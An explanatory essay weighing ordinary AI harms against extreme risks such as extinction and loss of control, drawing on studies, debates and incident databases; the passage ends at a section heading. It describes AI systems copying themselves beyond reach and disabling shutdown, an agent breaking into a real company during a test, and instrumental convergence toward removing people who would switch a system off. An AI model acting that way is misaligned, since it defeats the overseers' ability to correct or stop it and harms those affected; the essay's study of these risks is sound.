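# Conventional AI harms and extreme AI risks: which come first, and what that means for priorities

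## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does harm in ordinary ways. Chatbots give bad advice, fraudsters clone the voices of their victims' relatives, and there are signs that employers want fewer beginners in some kinds of office work. Many researchers also warn of something larger: future systems so capable that they could kill everyone, or slip out of human control for good. One common view of how the two sets of dangers relate is that the ordinary harms are arriving sooner and hitting harder than expected, that people can still prevent the extreme ones, and that priorities ought to follow. That view bundles together four statements:

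1. Conventional harms come before extreme ones.
2. They come sooner, and more acutely, than people expected.
3. Extreme risks remain avoidable.
4. Priorities should change as a result.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Fraud and bad advice could come before anything worse and still arrive exactly when forecasters expected. Extreme risks might be avoidable only through ten years of expensive preparation, in which case their avoidability would be a reason to spend on them now. The claims also require different evidence. Incident records and labour statistics can help establish the order of events, but showing that something happened "sooner than expected" also requires a dated forecast. Whether extreme risks are avoidable depends on what people could still do and how long it would take. Setting priorities requires a judgement about what matters, because counting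 incidents can't settle how to weigh a small chance of extinction against a certain loss of income.

The dispute took its present shape on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, answered at once that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. An editorial in *Nature*, which Price (2023) quotes and attacks in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Scientific American named wrongful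 arrests and deepfake pornography among the real threats, while Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, wanted people to discuss both. The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the risk at more than 10% within ten years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that AI is already causing harm but will not end the species by 2030. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was more afraid of people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others, and Jacobin's *AI Destruction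 Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argued that AI is already destructive. In October, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, defended the warnings on the ground that experts outside the companies share them. By November, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick was telling Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that he worried about a thousand other things, including jobs.

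### Conventional harm and extreme risk

*Conventional harm* is a familiar kind of harm that AI causes or worsens, and that is limited enough for society to recover from. It takes three forms. *Failure* is accidental harm from a system that does not work as its users or makers intended, such as when a chatbot invents a fact about a medicine and someone acts on it. *Abuse* is harm from people who deliberately use AI to hurt, deceive, steal from or attack others, such as a scammer who imitates an executive's voice to get a transfer approved. *Economic disruption* is the loss of jobs, pay or livelihoods because AI changes what work people buy and from whom. A small example is a publisher that stops hiring junior writers.

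*Extreme risk* is the chance of human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or so many deaths that recovery is doubtful. *Loss of control* means AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. One example would be a system that copies itself to computers its makers cannot reach, disables the means of shutting it down, and keeps pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

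The dividing line is therefore whether recovery is possible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws nearly the same line, calling disasters "catastrophic" if recovery is possible and "existential" if it is not. Its existential category also includes a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. The definition above covers such a regime only if AI systems, not people, hold the power.

The *International AI Safety Report* is a survey of the science that governments set in motion at the 2023 summit in Bletchley Park. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) instead group risks by how the harm comes about: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which arise when society and the economy adopt AI widely. They warn that these categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The categories also don't match the division between recoverable and unrecoverable harm, because each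 mechanism can produce both.

| Category in Bengio and colleagues | Conventional harm within it | Extreme risk within it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Abuse: scams, fake sexual images, manipulation, cyberattacks | Biological or chemical attack with mass death |
| Malfunctions | Failure: invented facts, flawed code, misleading advice | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Economic disruption; weaker critical thinking and loneliness among some users | Control that drains away as people leave more decisions to AI |

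Loneliness among users of companion apps does not fit well into any of the three conventional forms of harm. The app may be working as designed, its makers intend no harm, and nobody has lost a livelihood.

Gradual loss of control is more contentious because it challenges the distinction between conventional harms and extreme risks. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts decisive risk, an abrupt disaster caused by an advanced AI system, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller, connected disruptions weaken society until it crosses a critical threshold. If accumulative risk is real, some conventional harms are the early stages of an extreme one, so it is little comfort that they come first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, object to the division on other grounds. They hold that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to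 AI safety, whether it deals with bias or terrorism, and that each effort should be judged on its merits. Someone who accepts this can still ask which harms come first, but can't treat the label "catastrophic" as a reason in itself to put a problem in a separate field with separate experts.

### Three meanings of timing

*Onset* is the time at which a harm first occurs at a stated scale. The definition includes scale because the first harm from a cloned voice and the first year with a billion dollars in such losses may be years apart. Onsets should also differ between harms. In *machines of ruthless efficiency*, Carlini reasons that large-scale phishing needs models not much better than those available at the time of writing, mass surveillance needs slightly better ones, and mass unemployment needs considerably better ones.

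*Acuteness* is how much harm occurs in a short time once it has begun. If a million people lose their jobs over twenty years, retirement and retraining can absorb much of the shock, but they can't if the losses happen over two years. The timing of a harm can also be measured against a forecast. A harm can start early in a technology's history and still arrive later than people forecast at the time, so "sooner than expected" is unclear unless we know whose expectation it was and when they recorded it.

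Rising harm also has two possible sources. *Exposure* is the number of occasions on which a harm could occur, such as conversations, decisions or miles driven, and *harm per use* is the amount of harm divided by exposure:

total harm = exposure × harm per use

Exposure grows through *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from invention into products, firms and daily life. If diffusion multiplies the number of conversations by ten while each conversation becomes half as harmful, total harm still rises fivefold. People can then accurately call the technology more dangerous, because total harm has risen, or safer, because each conversation does less harm.

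The usual shorthand of "near-term" and "long-term" risks hides most of this. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the pair of words runs together four dimensions:

- capabilities: today's systems, or much more advanced ones
- impacts: immediate effects on society, or effects far in the future
- certainty: well-understood problems, or speculative ones
- extremity: problems of every size, or only the very large

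Even a single author can switch between these dimensions. One guide defines near-term issues by when society faces them and long-term issues by how advanced the AI has to be. An issue can also be near-term on one dimension but not on another. Algorithms already in use might entrench inequality for generations, which would be a distant impact of a current capability. An attack with an engineered virus next year would be near in time, speculative today and possibly extreme. The claim that conventional harms come first is only about when impacts occur. Readers who take "near-term" to also mean "well evidenced" and "moderate in size" are accepting two more claims without argument.

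### Avoidable, unlikely and distant

*Avoidable* means preventable by measures that people could still take in time. It differs from *unlikely*, which means improbable, and from *distant*, which means far off in time. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, which Price uses for a related purpose, illustrates the difference. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets concluded that the cold made it too dangerous to fly. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. Such a disaster was unlikely on any given flight by the estimate of NASA's own engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. This one was only a day away when the engineers raised their concerns, but managers could still have avoided it by postponing the launch.

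Price concludes from such cases that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. So extinction can't be dismissed just because it is unlikely, or just because it is distant. Prunkl and Whittlestone recall that when the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of the dangers of superhuman AI, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was imminent. Lazar and colleagues argued more carefully in 2023. They guessed that most signatories of the extinction statement thought runaway AI was still a way off, and inferred that more urgent risks deserved more weight. The guess may have been fair then, but it does not describe Coxon or Hubinger.

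Whether a harm is avoidable also depends on time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges urgency by whether the harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene effectively. By that measure, a harm that has never happened can still be urgent if there is little time to prevent it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible and argues that more urgent harms should be dealt with first, but which harms those are depends partly on how soon it will be too late to intervene in each. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that any path to extinction by rogue AI would pass checkpoints showing that the danger had become pressing. This supports calling the risk avoidable if people can recognise a checkpoint when they reach it and still have time to act. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic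 has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence weakens the case for avoidability, but only partly, since people could also decline to build it.

### Three hard cases

Suppose criminals use AI to mount a cyberattack that costs more than $100 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that asked experts to rate 24 AI risks, would count this as catastrophic, because its examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. By the test of recovery, the attack is a conventional harm, an instance of abuse, because the loss, though enormous for the victims, is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. The test is harder to apply if the attack shuts down electricity or hospitals for months, because money is then a poor measure of the damage. An expert who gives "catastrophe" a 10% chance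 in a survey may be thinking of a very expensive cyberattack, so the figure is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

A pandemic that a person engineers with AI's help is harder to classify. By cause it is abuse, and Bengio and colleagues accordingly file biological weapons under malicious use. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) likewise lists catastrophic misuse separately from loss of control. But the test of recovery depends on scale, not cause. An outbreak that health services contain is a conventional harm, while one that kills so many people that recovery is doubtful is an extreme risk, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. Lazar and colleagues argue that a "rogue human" with AI's assistance is more likely than a rogue AI to do any given harm, and at a much earlier stage. If they are right, an extreme outcome could come early through abuse, and classifying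 all abuse as conventional would make it true by definition that conventional harms come first. The recovery test is difficult to apply, however, because the same act with the same virus could be conventional or extreme depending on vaccines, luck and how quickly somebody notices, and because there is no agreed death toll at which recovery becomes doubtful.

In the last case, testers tell an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with limited human oversight, to break into a practice network, and it breaks into a real company instead. This is failure and not abuse because nobody meant to harm the company, although the testers did ask for an attack. It is not loss of control because people can switch the agent off once they find out. Bengio and colleagues draw the same line between today's unintended behaviour and scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The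 case is harder to classify in the hours or weeks before anyone finds out, when the agent is acting against its makers' wishes and nobody is stopping it. It may take an investigation to establish whether anybody could have. The break-in is also relevant to extreme risk. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control would take sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opening. A break-in like this is some evidence on all three, however little damage the company suffers.

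## Theoretical arguments about which harms come first

The usual argument that conventional harms come first needs no data. It has three premises:

1. Conventional harms take less capability than extreme ones.
2. Any user can cause them, whereas extreme harm takes an unusual system or an unusual person.
3. A person with a harmful aim can use AI before an AI system could pursue such an aim by itself.

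### Capability, numbers and motive

Carlini, a security researcher, makes the fullest case about capability. He ranks harms by the capability they require, with assistance in building a biological weapon above mass unemployment, and extinction at the top. He reasons that to kill everyone, an AI system would need a lot of intelligence. It would also need agency, the ability to act without human oversight, because people who reviewed such a plan would refuse to carry it out. A world with such systems would already have suffered the lesser harms, so he concludes that extinction is less likely than those harms and would always come later. Models at the bottom of the scale are too weak to do harm. In 2019 Carlini went to a dinner that OpenAI held about the dangers of GPT-2, an early language model, intending to argue that the company was too cautious. GPT-2 did no damage, but he now thinks that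 was because it wasn't capable enough, and that the people who worried about its successors were right.

This gives the order in which capabilities arrive, but the harms may come in a different one. A system that could replace accountants does not harm them until firms buy it. If firms take ten years to buy it, a much stronger system may exist by then.

The premise about users concerns exposure, since heavy use can make even rare harms frequent. If one conversation in a million leads somebody to act on dangerous advice, a chatbot that holds ten million conversations a day will cause about ten such cases daily. Heavy use doesn't multiply the chances of an engineered pandemic in the same way, because causing one takes materials, equipment, skill and a wish to kill strangers.

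The premise about motive comes from Lazar and colleagues, who expected a "rogue human" with AI's help well before a rogue AI. They mostly assert this, but there is a simple argument for it. A person already has the aim, money and the ability to act physically, so the AI only has to follow instructions. A rogue AI would have to acquire the aim in some other way and get past its developers. However, a company can train a new model, test it and use it for its own research before any outsider has access. During that time the model can act, while a criminal would have to steal it or get a job at the company. For the most capable systems, then, a rogue AI could come before a rogue human. This period inside the company matters much less if Lazar and colleagues were right that runaway AI would require a scientific advance nobody could anticipate.

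Carlini's main argument is that firms and criminals will use AI because it is cheap, even where a person would do the work better. This suggests that some harms could come before AI is much more capable. Banks already send callers through layers of automated menus because menus cost less than staff. Spear phishing, in which an attacker researches one victim and writes a message to fit, used to be worthwhile only for valuable targets because it took hours or days. A model can do the research in minutes, and by his count models became a hundred times cheaper in three years. Mass surveillance used to need employees who might object, leak or quit, and cheap AI removes that safeguard. A model that can't judge a rental application may also reject the tenant where a clerk could ask for help. Carlini is less worried about a single failure that costs billions than about a billion dollars of harm spread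 across a few hundred million people.

That argument is strong for failure and abuse, because prices can fall even if capability stalls. It is weaker for job losses, because a bank would still have to decide to replace its staff, then rebuild its procedures around the model without losing its customers. Carlini's own figures for Waymo, the driverless taxi company, illustrate the delay. Its weekly trips rose from 10,000 to 150,000 in the year to November 2024, yet he expected that even if this growth continued, Waymo would need at least three more years to overtake Uber.

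### Slow diffusion

If deployment turns capability into harm, the speed of deployment may matter more than the speed of research. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their account of AI on this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They distinguish methods (such as large language models), applications (the products companies build with those methods) and adoption (people and firms changing how they work to use the products). Each has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce sudden economic change. They expect the large economic effects to take decades.

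Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for productivity because factory owners had just swapped the steam engine for an electric one. The gains came when they redesigned the factory around the production line, which also meant new ways of training, hiring and managing people.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. There are good reasons to be cautious about newer methods. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in actual use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly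 learned to detect sepsis that doctors had already found. Learning by trial and error also takes longer when errors hurt people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of similar trial and error.

Use was also modest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. O'Reilly reports a similar gap inside ChatGPT, where fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users used some of the advanced features on a given day. These figures are now old, and we can't tell from one historical analogy how fast a technology that reaches users over the internet will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people don't necessarily use a technology once it is available, and that they change their habits no faster than before.

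People often cite the slow diffusion of AI as an argument against early catastrophe, but it counts at least as strongly against early economic disruption. If firms take decades to reorganise, job losses will be less acute. Early catastrophe becomes less likely for a related reason. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an organisation gives a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible, for example, would never be given a factory to run. So someone who uses slow diffusion to dismiss extinction risk can't also warn of sudden mass unemployment without explaining why employers would move so much faster than everyone else.

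The two authors' argument that slow diffusion delays AI's effects on jobs doesn't extend to abuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. In May 2026 the writer Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs but rejected their view of safety. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that the two arguments had always been separate. How much harm attackers do depends on whether AI helps them more than it helps defenders, and on how well society prepares. Their precedent is the early internet, when teenagers could bring down large shopping sites until defenders caught up through better browsers, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. They expect another rough period, with schools, hospitals and power grids exposed, because models that anyone can download are only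 months behind the best. Slow adoption also doesn't delay the harm when an agent breaks into a real company during a test, since no customer has adopted it yet.

Their view of AI that improves AI has shifted too. In 2025 they held that their argument would apply even if progress in methods sped up without limit. Narayanan said in a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework was correct unless there was some discontinuity, for instance from AI that builds its own successors. He still denied that anything a company achieved in its laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. By September, in a short note on Anthropic's automation figures, he added that people could lose control of AI if the loop closed fully, with no human bottleneck. He called such a loop a better target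 for regulation than superintelligence. Together, these positions leave open the opposite order, in which control fails while most people still have their jobs.

Outside the laboratories, the events of 2026 have mostly supported the slow-diffusion argument. Narayanan notes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet their engineers have not become obsolete. In the keynote he estimated that coding is perhaps a third of an engineer's work, and that the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. He also reported that over about two years the accuracy of AI agents rose sharply while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy succeeds at the same 70% of tasks every time, a firm can hand it those tasks, but if it fails at any task three times in ten, it is close to useless without supervision. Other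 observations fit the argument less neatly. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in 2026 Narayanan called their employment more or less stable. When Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92, Kapoor and Narayanan, with three co-authors, criticised much of the write-up but granted that agents can now work almost alone on some tasks for very long periods.

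### Faster research inside the laboratory

None of this settles how fast AI can advance inside the companies that make it, where the maker is also the customer. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the worry to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every such activity could therefore design better machines, and Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion". The current version of the argument, *recursive self-improvement*, can start with something weaker:

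1. An AI system takes over part of the work of AI research.
2. The work goes faster, so the next system arrives sooner and takes over more of it.
3. The company uses each system on its own research at once, with no customers to persuade.
4. Courts, schools and employers adapt at their old speed.

Extreme capability could then exist while most employers are still working out how to use a model from three years earlier. Carlini acknowledges that his argument fails in that case. If only days or weeks separate the first generally capable model from a superhuman one, the lesser harms may still start first, but nobody will have time to learn from them.

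There is some evidence that the loop has begun. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help, with substantial uncertainty. As Salvaggio points out, Anthropic commissioned the work, withheld the most useful evidence from publication and was about to sell shares to the public. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, shares those reservations but argues that a crude form of self-improvement is already under way. Companies pay experts to turn their jobs into practice tasks with scoring rules, models train on thousands of them, and AI agents now help with every part of that process. Import AI (2026), a newsletter written from inside the industry, expects immense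 change, perhaps within two years, and argues that a slowdown, if people could coordinate one, would probably be good because it would give humanity more time to cope.

One of Narayanan's two main objections is that "self-improvement" covers everything from a program that tests thousands of small adjustments, which researchers have had for years, to a system that replaces the worldwide community whose ideas go into AI. He expects near-term gains in things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much smaller gains in work that takes creativity or judgement. His other objection is that the bottlenecks to superintelligence lie outside the laboratory. If a machine had brilliant ideas for curing cancer, they would still have to be tested in clinical trials with thousands of patients, which take 10 to 15 years.

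The example of clinical trials is a better argument that AI's benefits will arrive slowly than that its dangers will. Medicine is slow partly because doctors must show that a treatment doesn't hurt people, and somebody who wants to hurt people can skip that step. But Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack still requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, whatever the attacker has learned from a chatbot. Software has fewer physical limits, so if faster research brings one extreme danger forward, it is more likely to be a cyberattack or an escaped AI system than a plague.

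### An illustrative example

The disagreement is partly about how fast AI capability grows and how fast society absorbs it. An example with made-up numbers shows how the order of harms depends on both.

Let month 0 be the time when AI becomes capable enough to disrupt jobs on a large scale. Suppose that the disruption follows 36 months later, because firms take that long to reorganise. Suppose also that extreme capability lies 6 doublings beyond the level at month 0. If each doubling takes *T* months, then:

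month of extreme capability = 6 × *T*

Disruption therefore comes first only if *T* is longer than 6 months.

| Time per doubling | Disruption of jobs | Extreme capability | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | month 36 | month 42 | disruption |
| 4 months | month 36 | month 24 | extreme capability |
| 7 months, then 20% shorter each time | month 36 | about month 26 | extreme capability |
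| 7 months, then 20% longer each time | month 36 | about month 70 | disruption |

A three-month change in the doubling time is enough to reverse the order. The row with shrinking doublings is a simple version of self-improvement, in which the six doublings take 7, 5.6, 4.5, 3.6, 2.9 and 2.3 months. If the shrinking continued forever, the total would never exceed 35 months, so any number of doublings could happen before the first jobs were lost. This is Good's intelligence explosion, though no real process could continue like that for long. In the last row, bottlenecks such as scarce chips or slow experiments make each step harder than the one before, and disruption comes first by a wide margin.

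Slow adoption by itself makes it *more* likely that extreme capability comes before mass unemployment. If firms in the example need 20 years instead of 36 months, disruption comes at month 240, and it comes first only if each doubling takes more than 40 months. Anyone who believes in slow adoption and still expects conventional harms to come first therefore needs either slow growth in capability or a reason why capability alone can't cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor offer the second. They argue that benefits and risks both arise mainly when people deploy AI, so an extremely capable system that nobody has given any power is not yet a disaster. The central disagreement is then whether such a system could take power that nobody gave it.

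The model omits failure and abuse, which need little or no reorganisation by employers and so would start at or before month 0 in every row. Only economic disruption might come either before or after extreme capability. The model also gives a date for extreme *capability* but not for extreme harm, which requires more than capability and might never come. It treats capability as a single quantity, although real systems are much better at some things than at others. The 36-month lag could also change. Better AI could help firms reorganise faster, managers could stop hiring in anticipation, and laws or a public backlash could slow everything down.

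The distance to extreme capability, 6 doublings, is as uncertain as the doubling time. If it were 10, extreme capability would arrive at month 40 even with a 4-month doubling time, and job losses would again come first. METR's finding is only about speed, and if it is taken at face value and applied to every laboratory, the doubling time would fall from 7 months to 3.5. Nobody has measured how many doublings away the dangerous level is.

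### When conventional harms lead to extreme ones

So far the two kinds of harm have been separate runners in a race. Some theories instead make one the cause of the other.

The argument for decisive risk, the standard picture from which Kasirzadeh departs, usually depends on two theses that Nick Bostrom set out. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a brilliant system's only goal might be to make paper clips. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that such a system, whatever its goal, would try to preserve itself and remove obstacles, including people who might switch it off. Biased hiring software and fake news may come earlier, but they play no part in this account of the disaster.

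In Kasirzadeh's alternative, accumulative risk, conventional AI harms come first and lead to the catastrophe. Misinformation, biased decisions, lost privacy, malicious use, unaccountable systems, and political and economic instability worsen one another and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks. Then a further shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

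Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen had described similar causal paths in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). In their account, existing AI makes catastrophe from other known sources more likely by shifting the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and by making it harder for people to learn what is true and to act together. For example, a government that misreads a rival in a crisis might start a nuclear war without any superintelligent machine being involved. This theory is more modest than Kasirzadeh's because it requires only a higher chance of disasters that were already possible, not a general collapse.

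The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, tells a more detailed story in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). He calls it the "hot mess" and guesses that if the arrival of very capable AI goes badly, it will probably go badly in this sort of way, with no single cause. One version runs as follows:

1. People blame AI for large job losses, fairly or not, and public opinion sours.
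2. The construction of data centres slows, computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients.
3. A terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does serious but not catastrophic damage.
4. The American government panics and bars all new models from general release, so only the laboratories and the security services have the best ones.
5. Rumours spread about what those models can do, and China begins a secret programme of its own.
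6. One side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

The jobs and the terrorist attack matter here mainly because of how people react to them. In Kasirzadeh's theory, small harms leave society too weak to respond, whereas in Barak's, a strong response to a small harm is one of the steps towards disaster. A government guarding against both would have to act early and avoid panic.

It is hard to say what would refute these theories. Kasirzadeh leaves the position of the critical threshold outside the scope of the paper, and without it, society could survive any number of years and still collapse the next. A fairer test would be how quickly society recovers from shocks of similar size, such as a bank failure, a disputed election or a large cyberattack. If AI erodes resilience, recovery should take increasingly long. If it stays as quick as before while AI spreads and its harms grow,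 that would be evidence against the theory. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paths are easier to examine because researchers can study each link, for instance whether false images have made any real crisis worse.

Barak admits that the hot mess is unpredictable by nature, and he defines it partly as a catch-all, so no single event could refute the whole category. The particular story is testable, since a serious attack using AI followed by a narrow, sensible law would count against its fourth step. Like any long story, it is also improbable as told. If each of its six steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 1 in 64 chance. This doesn't count against Barak, because he offers the story only as one outline among many, but readers can easily mistake a vivid sequence for a likely one.

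Narayanan and Kapoor worry about much the same social harms as Kasirzadeh, including inequality, lost trust and the decline of the free press, but doubt that these harms lead to extinction. They blame people and organisations pursuing their own interests, with AI amplifying the effects. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought crowded cities, harsh working conditions and inequality, and also political movements against these problems. In that one case, disruption built up for decades without ending in collapse. Any precedent would have to be of this kind, because a society that had collapsed permanently would no longer exist to provide one.

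### Whether small disasters act as warnings

The view that conventional harms will come first is reassuring largely because people may learn from them, as they sometimes do. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, new curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers that halt it. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, mines, meatpacking and aviation as industries that raced to the bottom on safety until regulation made companies pay for their carelessness. More recently, Cruise, one of the more aggressive driverless-car companies, lost its licence and fell behind the more careful Waymo.

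Unlike driverless car companies, social media companies had weak reasons to fix their recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to how easily people can trace harm to its cause. When a driverless car hits someone, everybody knows which company built it, but researchers still disagree about what news feeds do to their users. Time also matters, because transport has had more than a century to develop its standards. In the first decades of the car, people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety at all.

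Barak similarly contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change, and fears that AI may resemble climate change in being diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it suddenly speeds up. Carlini considers the possibility that people will get used to the harms while courts argue over liability and the technology advances. On this reasoning, society would learn a fair amount from a traceable accident but little from loneliness, biased screening or a slow loss of trust, which are the harms the accumulative theory depends on.

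An AI agent's escape from a test should be easy to learn from, because there is one developer to question and usually a record of what the agent did. The responses in 2026 were mixed. A security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, helped set off a surge of alarm that September. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, estimates that such surges have occurred at least once a year since an open letter called for a pause in 2023. In the same month, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. The risks got plenty of attention, but attention that returns every year and fades is closer to tolerating the problem than correcting it. The essay *Locked Down* gives the pessimistic reading that "small things keep going wrong while big risks are getting closer."

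A warning also has to reach people who can act on it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites two further incidents that came to light only later, one at RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. It argues that even Europe's reporting duty has important limits. Barak expects warning signs before any loss of control, in part because he thinks the misbehaviour of current models is not yet adversarial. Those signs will help only if somebody sees them, and the people best placed to see them in unreleased models work for the companies with the most to lose from reporting them.

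## Incident counts and what they show once use is taken into account

The theories in the previous section predict an order of events. People mostly test these predictions against two public databases that collect reports of harm from AI. Both databases have grown quickly, which is consistent with the view that conventional harms are coming sooner and doing more damage, but the growth could have several other causes.

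### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, depends on volunteers. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes harm or near harm involving an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that the database had received 5,866 submissions and that 123 named people had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit cases they happen to read about rather than searching for them.

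The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other database, which is almost entirely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups the articles about each event and passes on the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
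2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly have done so.
3. The models then classify the individual articles, and if most of them disagree with the first label, the label changes.
4. Another model merges entries that seem to describe the same event.

Around ten events a day remain after the OECD's filtering procedure, which it introduced in November 2024. It has been re-sorting its older cases to match. The OECD's monitor collects articles for only four days after an event and is likely to treat later articles as a new event. Lawsuits and inquests come months later, so one death can produce several entries.

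### The rising count

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, gives 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) notes that the previous edition gave 149 for 2023. Until 2022 the count had stayed under 100 a year. It grew by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, a fast but steady rate. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest month, and averaged 326 a month over six months, about eleven times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025.

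These totals will change, because editors keep adding cases to earlier years. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. It held 1,460 when Mengesha and colleagues wrote a few months later. Some of the added incidents may be old cases, so the increase doesn't show how many new ones occurred in 2026.

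Williams and Scurrell consider such figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of grave events. They are probably right about the level. But a count that misses the same proportion of cases every year still gives the right trend, so the trend goes wrong only if the proportion changes:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

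Exposure has certainly grown. ChatGPT alone went from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.

The share of cases that reaches the database could easily have changed too. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a case must get through. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record that survives and pass that record to someone who will report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If 70% of cases get through each stage, the database records about 12% of all cases. If victims, journalists and volunteers become slightly more alert and 80% get through each stage, it records about 26%, so the count more than doubles without any increase in harm.

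Some harms also pass these stages much more easily than others. If a chatbot shocks an American user and the exchange goes viral, the case will probably be recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few speak English might never be recorded, because no single victim can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the problem. The databases therefore over-represent sudden, visible events reported in English relative to slow or private ones. Contributors to the AI Incident Database can label each case by type of harm, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most records lack such labels, so the labels can't show whether failure or abuse accounts for more of the growth.

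### Checking the counts against other records

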